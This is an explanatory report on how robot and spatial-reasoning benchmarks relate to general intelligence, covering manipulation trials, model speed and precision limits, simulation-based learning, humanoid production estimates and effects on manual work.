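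Scores depend heavily on how hard the questions are. On a different test with almost the same name, *ERQA-Plus* (Yang and Fernando, 2026) reports 83.4% for Qwen3-VL-32B, an openly available model. Comparing models with people is more informative. On MindCube, which asks about scenes shown in several pictures, people scored 94.5%, Gemini 3 Pro scored 63.9%, and the model in *Spatial-TTT* (March 2026) scored 76.2%.

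### Trials with robots

A manipulation trial gives a robot an instruction and checks what it does. For example, *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simulated household robot the instruction "reach the second tool from the left". Its tasks come from BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulator of everyday activities.

LIBERO, a popular simulated test, is no longer hard in its original form. The best reported success rate was 98.6% in October 2026, according to *ΔWAM* (2026).

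Tests on real robots are harder to standardise. For *RoboArena* (2025), evaluators at seven institutions chose their own tasks and ran two anonymous policies one after the other in the same conditions. The resulting rankings were closer to those from an exhaustive comparison than were rankings from the usual small, fixed sets of tasks.

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to several kinds of robot. By the end of October 2026 the researchers had made 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, and every system struggled to complete tasks reliably. In separate trials with a humanoid, no policy completed any of five tasks, even after training on 100 demonstrations of each. The policies' average progress ranged from 13.3% to 23.2%. People recorded the demonstrations by operating the humanoid remotely, so its body could do the tasks and the failures came mainly from its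 software.

### Whether the two scores rise together

Chen, Huang and colleagues had some of the same models both answer questions about simulated homes and write programs to control a robot in them. Each model could revise its program over ten practice attempts before the final test.

| Model | Correct answers about single images | Tasks completed by its programs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 47.3% |
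| Gemini 3 | 77.8% | 33.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70.5% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 50.6% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 46.8% | 5.1% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.7, where 1 would mean that the models rank in the same order in both. This correlation mostly reflects the gap between the three leading commercial models and the two small ones. Among the leading three, the model with the worst answers completed the most tasks. All the programs also used the same separate vision tools, so the better ones probably succeeded more because of planning and coding than because of vision.

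Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM4VLA*, removed the programming by turning nine vision-language models into robot policies. They added less than 1% new parameters to each model and trained them all on the same robot data. Models that were better at general visual questions also did better on CALVIN, a simulated test with up to five tasks in a row. On LIBERO and SimplerEnv, two other simulated tests, there was no apparent relationship. The smallest model, KosMos-2, scored highest on SimplerEnv, with 60.4%. But each model had only 96 attempts there, and KosMos-2 beat Qwen3VL-8B by two successes, so a modest correlation could easily have gone unnoticed.

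Zhang and colleagues also gathered better evidence by deliberately changing a model's perception. Extra training on spatial questions raised one model's VSI-Bench score by about 15%, but the policy built from that model didn't control the robot any better. Six other kinds of extra training, including pointing at objects and producing depth maps, didn't help either.

Training the model's vision encoder to predict robot actions did help. Success on SimplerEnv rose from 27.6% to 45.7% when the encoder stayed fixed during later robot training, but only from 56.3% to 59.4% when it could keep learning. The visual details needed to answer a question therefore seem to differ from those needed to guide a robot arm. Learning from pictures and text still matters, because policies that started without it failed badly on CALVIN and SimplerEnv.

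The strongest correlation comes from a test that requires models to specify a robot's movements rather than just give an answer. *VRBench* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had models look at three pictures of a scene and write out the gripper's whole path as 36 positions, with instructions to open or close. Six of the models then directed a simulated robot through the same 50 tasks. Both tests ranked the six in the same order, which had a 1 in 720 probability of happening by chance. A test without a robot can therefore predict how well a model will direct one, if the model has to specify the movements.

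Even in those trials, a separate policy, π0.5, controlled the arm. It completed 21 of the 50 tasks by itself, but only 18, 16 and 14 when the three weakest models directed it.

### What a question leaves out

A model can usually take as long as it needs to answer a question, but a robot holding a glass has to react at once. Hansen and Xu write that accurate spatial reasoning "is not enough" for robots, which must also "think fast". Their model leaves the movements to a separate policy. When it locates an event in a video, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee, it is off by an average of 0.96 seconds, enough time for a dropped glass to fall about 4.5 m.

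Larger models can be much slower. In one test from *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), the robot company Galbot had the model steer a simulated walking robot. A 30-second run required 250 calls to the model, averaging 39.86 seconds each, or about 2.8 hours in total. The simulator paused during each call, which is impossible in the real world.

Slowness only partly explains Astra's poor dexterity, since it also struggled to turn objects in a simulated hand when Galbot did not count its thinking time. Astra kept a cylinder at the required angle for 0.5% of the time steps, compared with 77% for a policy trained only for that task. With a rectangular block, the figures were 4.4% and 63.5%. Astra never dropped the block, but it rarely shifted its fingers to new contact points, so the block turned too slowly. The specialised policy had an advantage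 because it used different sensor data and chose a new action at every step.

A model can also answer a question correctly despite errors that would ruin a grasp. On the stricter of VRBench's two scales, a gripper position 1 cm outside the acceptable region scores only 37% and doesn't count as a completed grasp. In one trial, Google's Gemini 4 Argon planned to pick up a spatula and press a piece of chicken with it. It chose the correct object and order, which might have earned full marks in a multiple-choice test, but it would have closed the gripper 15 cm from the acceptable part of the handle.

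Better information about the target helps a robot, but not enough to make it reliable. When Chen, Huang and colleagues marked the correct object with a dot in the robot's camera image, the share of tasks completed rose from 27.9% to 44.8%. The robot still failed more than half the tasks, even though it no longer had to work out which object to use.

Pictures don't record force or friction. Astra's plan for putting a piece of cake into a mixer bowl scored 99.6 out of 100 on VRBench, but in the simulated trial the cake slipped from the gripper and landed beside the bowl. This is one case, and π0.5 controlled the gripper, so the evidence for this cause is weaker than the evidence for time and precision.

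Finally, a robot's mistakes can change what it has to do next. If it knocks over a cup, it then has to deal with a wet table, while a wrong answer on a perception test leaves the next question unchanged. Failures also add up over a long task, as they did when OpenAI's robot hand worked on a Rubik's cube.

In Zhang and colleagues' CALVIN trials, one policy completed the first task 93.5% of the time and all five in a row 69.3% of the time. If each task independently had a 93.5% chance of success, the policy would complete all five 71.5% of the time, so the accumulated risk of failure explains nearly all of the decline. But those figures count only unbroken runs of success, so they don't show how well a robot copes after a mistake. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence about that, because in its tests the robot's arm started in unfamiliar positions, much as it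 might after an earlier error. Modest changes to the arm's starting position or the camera's viewpoint could reduce success from 95% to below 30%.

### High scores from memorised layouts

LIBERO-Plus also changes the lighting, background, image noise, object layout and wording of instructions. It contains 10,030 test tasks, according to *See What Matters* (2026). The table shows results from *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) for three models trained only on ordinary LIBERO.

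| Model | Moved camera | Unfamiliar starting position | Reworded instruction | New background | All seven changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.8% | 3.5% | 23.0% | 34.8% | 15.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 56.4% | 31.9% | 79.5% | 93.3% | 69.6% |
| LaST<sub>0</sub> | 80.2% | 36.3% | 81.8% | 88.8% | 73.2% |

The two better models perform well with a new background, but they fail about two-thirds of the time from an unfamiliar starting position. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) exposed a similar weakness by moving objects and slightly altering tasks. The models it tested, including π0.5, could exceed 90% success on ordinary LIBERO, but their success rates nearly collapsed after these changes. They had apparently learned much more about where to reach in a particular scene than about how to find an object.

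The fairly high scores for reworded instructions are weak evidence that models follow instructions, because Fei and colleagues found that models tend to ignore them completely. A robot that always does the same thing in the same scene will succeed however the request is worded, as long as the task stays the same.

Chen, Huang and colleagues tested for this by using scenes from the training data but requesting a different object from the one the robot had learned to reach for. In these scenes, their basic policy went for the correct object only 16.1% of the time and committed to a wrong one in 70% of attempts. In new scenes, it went for the correct object 41.6% of the time. In one trial, the instruction was to reach for the largest food item, a box of oatmeal, but the robot reached for a bag of crisps, as it had learned to do in that scene.

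Developers can reduce these weaknesses. By October 2026, the model in *ΔWAM* succeeded 96.2% of the time from unfamiliar starting positions and 91.2% of the time with reworded instructions, although moved cameras and large rearrangements of objects remained difficult. But once developers have worked on all seven changes, a high score is weaker evidence of how a robot would cope with a change they haven't worked on.

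### Physical skill as evidence of general intelligence

How much a physical test reveals about general intelligence depends on how often narrow systems pass it. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a robot is generally intelligent, and that such a robot would pass the test 60% of the time. If narrow robots pass with probability q, Bayes' theorem gives the chance that a robot which passes is generally intelligent:

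P = (0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × q)

If narrow robots pass a test half the time, a pass raises the observer's estimate only from 10% to 12%. If they pass 2% of the time, a pass raises the estimate from 10% to 77%, and a failure lowers it only to 4%.

Tests of dexterity alone are often closer to the easy test in this example. The policy that far outperformed Astra at turning a cylinder had trained only on that task, and a machine with a motor for each face can solve a Rubik's cube in a fraction of a second. Some animals' dexterity is similarly narrow. Weaverbirds knot grass into nests with their beaks, and spiders place threads very precisely, but neither can apply its skill to much else.

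Raccoons and octopuses are harder cases because they can learn to open containers unlike anything their ancestors encountered. This is good evidence that they learn flexibly about objects. But neither animal can learn algebra or plan a train journey, so even varied dexterity doesn't imply the range of abilities that AGI requires.

Unfamiliar tasks are better at separating general systems from narrow ones. Galbot compared Astra with π0.5 in simulated kitchens, with 25 attempts per system in each category:

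| Kind of task | π0.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Single skill, in π0.5's training data | 13 | 7 |
| Several skills combined, in π0.5's training data | 3 | 4 |
| Several skills combined, new to π0.5 | 1 | 14 |

The specialised policy did better on the familiar single skills, while the general model, Astra, did far better on the new combinations. This supports the claim that physical skill is evidence of general intelligence, provided the tasks are unfamiliar. But Astra's advantage probably came from working out what to do, which a test at a computer could also measure. The specialised policy did much better when the task depended most on the fingers, as in turning the cylinder.

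Physical skill also doesn't yet look like a single ability that one test could measure. Nguyen and colleagues ranked control policies separately on different robots, and the rankings agreed at only 0.24, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. Each robot had its own set of tasks, which may explain part of the disagreement. Even so, a policy's success with one robot and set of tasks is a poor guide to how it would do with others.

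### What a convincing physical test would need

A convincing test would prevent developers from preparing for the tasks. The organisers would keep the objects, rooms and instructions secret until the trial. They would also make several different requests in the same room to catch robots that ignore instructions. One system would have to attempt every task, with the same small number of demonstrations for each new one.

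A test of manual skill would also have to include different kinds of tasks. *Toward Embodied AGI* (Wang and Sun, 2025) proposes five levels of physical AI, and a robot reaches the third only if it can handle activities as different as grasping and dancing. The paper places the robots of 2025 between the first and second levels. The fifth level also requires self-awareness and an understanding of social relationships, which a test of manual skill can leave out.

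Some tasks should depend on touch, such as picking ripe fruit without bruising it, and damage should count as failure. Otherwise a system might pass the test with good planning and simple grasps. Astra succeeded without a trained robot policy in 49 of 50 attempts at simulated tasks that mostly involved picking things up and putting them down. The clock should also keep running while the model thinks.

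Independent operators should run the trials without knowing which system they are testing, and publish every attempt. Such testing takes a lot of work. RoboColosseum employs up to 30 full-time operators, and its rankings took about 1,000 comparisons to stabilize, or 400 to 500 when software chose the most informative pairs.

Comparing policies in pairs shows only which is better, and both may be bad. The organisers could set an absolute standard by including a skilled person, operating the same robot remotely, among the anonymous competitors. If a policy did as well as that person across hundreds of unfamiliar tasks, it would have matched human skill within the limits of the robot's body.

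## Whether a system without a body could acquire physical skill later

A model that fails every test of manual skill today might still be able to learn once somebody connects it to a robot. This possibility is the basis of an argument that general intelligence doesn't require a body:

1. A system that can reason about any subject can do robotics research, write control code and design training for robots.
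2. Given suitable hardware, this work is enough to produce physical skill.
3. So such a system can acquire physical skill whenever somebody supplies a robot.
4. So a body is an accessory to general intelligence and not a requirement for it.

Being able to learn physical skills later is enough to qualify as AGI only under some definitions. A model that could learn to cook doesn't yet meet a definition that requires cooking, but it might already meet ARC Prize's definition if it could learn quickly enough.

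### Models that program robots

Language models first helped train robots by setting the rewards for reinforcement learning. In 2023, Eureka used GPT-4 to write reward functions as code and revise them based on the results, and a simulated hand learned to spin a pen. Its successor, DrEureka, also set how much conditions such as friction varied in the simulation, so that the policy would work on a real robot.

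Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested whether a model could help people with an unfamiliar machine. Eight of the company's researchers, none of them robotics experts, tried to make robot dogs fetch a beach ball. They worked in two teams of four, only one of which could use Claude. The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks both teams completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Neither team got a robot to fetch the ball autonomously.

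*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) repeated most of the programming tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 working almost alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop and approved its commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, such as connecting to the camera, Opus 4.7 took less than 10 minutes, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without. But it also failed to fetch the ball. It could get the robot behind the ball and knock the ball towards the start, but not with enough control. People steering the robot by hand had fetched the ball after some practice, and a researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that did so.

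Other models have carried out whole cycles of robotics research. Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ENPIRE*, gave coding agents real two-armed robots and had them write training code, run trials, study the failures and try again. The agents developed policies that reached 99% success on tasks such as putting pins into 4 mm holes. That figure allows eight retries, and a policy that succeeded on only 44% of individual attempts could reach it with eight independent attempts. People also helped the agents build the systems that reset the scene and judged each result.

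*CaP-X* (2026) reports that most work on coding agents for robots still relied on human-designed interfaces that already contained much of the task's structure. The evidence therefore supports the first premise well for programming and experimenting within a framework that people set up, but less well for robotics research from start to finish.

### Models that control robots directly

A model that can write control code may still control a robot poorly. In *Butter-Bench* (2025), Andon Labs had language models direct a small wheeled robot through household deliveries. The robot had no hands, so the test mostly measured planning, navigation and understanding people. The best model scored 40%, while people steering the robot through the same interface averaged 95%. The six models tested included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, according to Digitimes, so the results predate the rapid progress of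 2026.

In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave newer models a simulated arm in a kitchen. When the models chose every movement themselves, they completed 0% to 5.5% of the tasks, even though the simulator paused while they thought. They did far better when a trained robot policy proposed movements that they could accept or change. But on familiar tasks, every model did worse than the policy did alone, because the models sometimes overruled good proposals. The strongest models had some success on three new tasks that the policy always failed.

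*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.5% of 2,100 simulated trials, ahead of all 40 specialised policies on the leaderboard. This was a large advance on GPT-5.5, which succeeded in 0.9% with the same controls. But Astra succeeded in only 4% of trials on precision tasks, and it never inserted a set of tubes, which the best specialised policy did 59% of the time.

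The same pattern appeared on real hardware. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes connecting Astra to eight robots without training it on any of them, though people supplied some written guidance.

| Task | Successes |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
| Folding cloth, on one robot | 2 of 4 |
| Navigating and searching, on one mobile robot | 9 of 23 |
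| Inserting a plug, on three robots | 0 of 11 |

While holding a flower over a vase with one arm, Astra also moved its other arm to get a view of the opening from the wrist camera. This is planning applied to a physical problem, and it transferred to a robot that Astra had never controlled. Astra's reasoning was little help in inserting a plug, which depends more on feeling and correcting contact.

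Speed is part of the problem. Berman and colleagues estimate that a legged robot needs about 83 commands a second to stay balanced, while language models could produce one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, so the models would have to become 200 to 400 times faster.

However, the second premise doesn't require the model to control the robot directly. The model could train a small, fast policy to do that. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a simulated football match in which coding agents control two humanoids. Some agents got a graphics processor, training software and an example of how to use it. Most of these agents trained a policy, and they won four of 20 matches. Agents without this equipment wrote the walking movements by hand and lost or drew all 20. Astra beat its opponent 10–8 with the equipment and lost 3–13 without it.

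A model that is too slow to control a body can sometimes produce a program fast enough to do it. How much practice that program needs in the physical world is a harder question.

### The cost of practice in the physical world

A computer can run a simulation faster than real time and undo any mistake. Wang and colleagues measured how much this helps. Astra solved 77% of 391 difficult simulated tasks when it could read the exact state of the simulation and restart at will, but only 30% when it had to rely on the robot's sensors and couldn't restart. In separate runs, they added each advantage to the robot-like conditions:

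| What Astra received | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Sensor readings only | 28% |
| Exact positions of objects | 45% |
| Unlimited restarts | 53% |
| Both | 68% |

Being able to restart helped more than perfect perception, but a real robot that breaks a glass can't restart with the glass intact. Its own parts also overheat and wear out. In the trials on eight robots, a finger reached 62 °C after repeated attempts to grasp an object, and an overheated torso ended both attempts to collect flowers. More reasoning can reduce the number of trials a robot needs, but it can't shorten the time it takes a hinge to wear out, which engineers must wait for to learn how long it lasts.

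Better use of simulation is the most promising reply. In *SimEX* (Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent builds a rough simulation of a workspace from a photograph and practises there on tasks it invents. It then makes five attempts at each task on the real robot, which take about ten minutes in total. After each attempt, it corrects the simulation and uses it to test several possible repairs. The resulting programs stowed plates in 10 of 10 trials, folded a towel in 8 of 10, and scanned and stowed objects in 8 of 10. A method modelled on DrEureka, which went straight from simulation to the robot, succeeded in 2 of 30 trials.

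This is good evidence for the second premise, because the agent had no demonstrations and its simulation of the towel was crude. But all three tasks used one kind of robot with grippers, and a person reset the scene between attempts. None of the tasks required the delicate finger control that a simulator is most likely to get wrong.

Another reply is to use many robots at once. Xiao and colleagues found that using eight robots instead of one cut the time needed to learn to push a T-shaped block into place from about five hours to two. Total robot time rose from about five hours to 16, partly because the agents spent more time reading one another's results while the robots stood idle. Faster models would reduce that idle time, so physical trials weren't yet the only thing slowing the research down.

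Robots may also need data that only bodies can produce. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that on a set of simulated tasks, Astra alone succeeded 16% of the time, and π0.5, a policy trained on robot data, succeeded 7% of the time. The success rate rose to 54% when Astra reviewed π0.5's proposed movements and could also study demonstrations. Much of that improvement came from the recorded experience of other bodies, which weakens the claim that reasoning alone is enough but doesn't mean that the reasoner must have had a body itself. People and robots have already recorded a great deal of such experience, though far less than the text that language models learned from.

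### How quickly manufacturers could make robots

Even perfect control software needs robots to run on. It could almost immediately improve existing robots that had good enough cameras and grippers, but few humanoids exist. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate for Epoch AI that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids and 570,000 robotic arms in 2025. Humanoid production had been doubling every six months, but it started from a very small base, and most of the robots were for research and marketing.

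They then suppose that robots become useful enough at the end of 2027 to create enormous demand. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China at best, and usually two years or more in the West. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. Current supply would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if every suitable reducer went into them.

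| Humanoids a year by the end of 2030 | Denain and Rivière's assessment |
|---|---|
| 1.5–3 million | Clearly achievable |
| 5–10 million | Plausible if the supply of reducers grows quickly |
| Over 15 million | Would need unusual luck and probably simple hands |

Hands make the shortage worse. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators, the parts that power movement, in each hand. If most makers copied it, each robot could need three or more times as many reducers. The robots best suited to delicate work would therefore be the hardest to mass-produce.

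Billions of people do physical work. At 10 million robots a year, it would take 33 years to replace one billion of them, even if each robot worked around the clock and did the work of three people. If production doubled every year from that level, it would take just over five years. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human managers run the expansion, and they leave out robots that build robots. Either assumption could make their estimates too low, but changing them would make little difference at the beginning, when there are few capable robots to do the building.

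### What work would be left for people

If AI masters desk work years before manual work, most jobs will include some tasks that AI can do and some that still need a person. An AI could diagnose a fault in a boiler, order the part and write the invoice, but a person would have to fit the part. It could design an experiment and analyse the results while a technician handled the samples. Anthropic tried a small version of this in Project Vend, in which Claude ran a shop in the company's office and people did the physical work.

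The gain in such jobs depends on how much of the time is desk work. If that share is d and AI reduces it to almost nothing, each worker's output can rise by a factor of up to:

1/(1 − d)

An AGI that can only do computer work might not close the gap in manual skill as quickly as it proves theorems, partly because robotics research requires physical experiments. Automating the computer work in a job doesn't by itself shorten the physical work. If AI took over the quotes and paperwork that fill 20% of a plumber's week, the plumber could do 25% more plumbing. A scientist who spends half of a project at a computer could finish projects twice as fast, but no faster unless the AI also found ways to run fewer experiments.

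During the delay, robots would take over some physical work, most likely jobs where objects are rigid, mistakes do little harm and slowness is acceptable, such as moving boxes overnight. People would keep the work where contact is delicate or a mistake is hard to undo, including most surgery, repairs in old buildings, and helping a frail person out of the bath, where a robot that has to pause to plan would react too late to a slip.

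Demand for manual workers would probably rise, since cheap design and planning would make more building and repair worthwhile. Their wages might not rise, because people who had lost desk jobs would compete for the same work. Some of that work would be in robot factories. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 people to build the plants and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.
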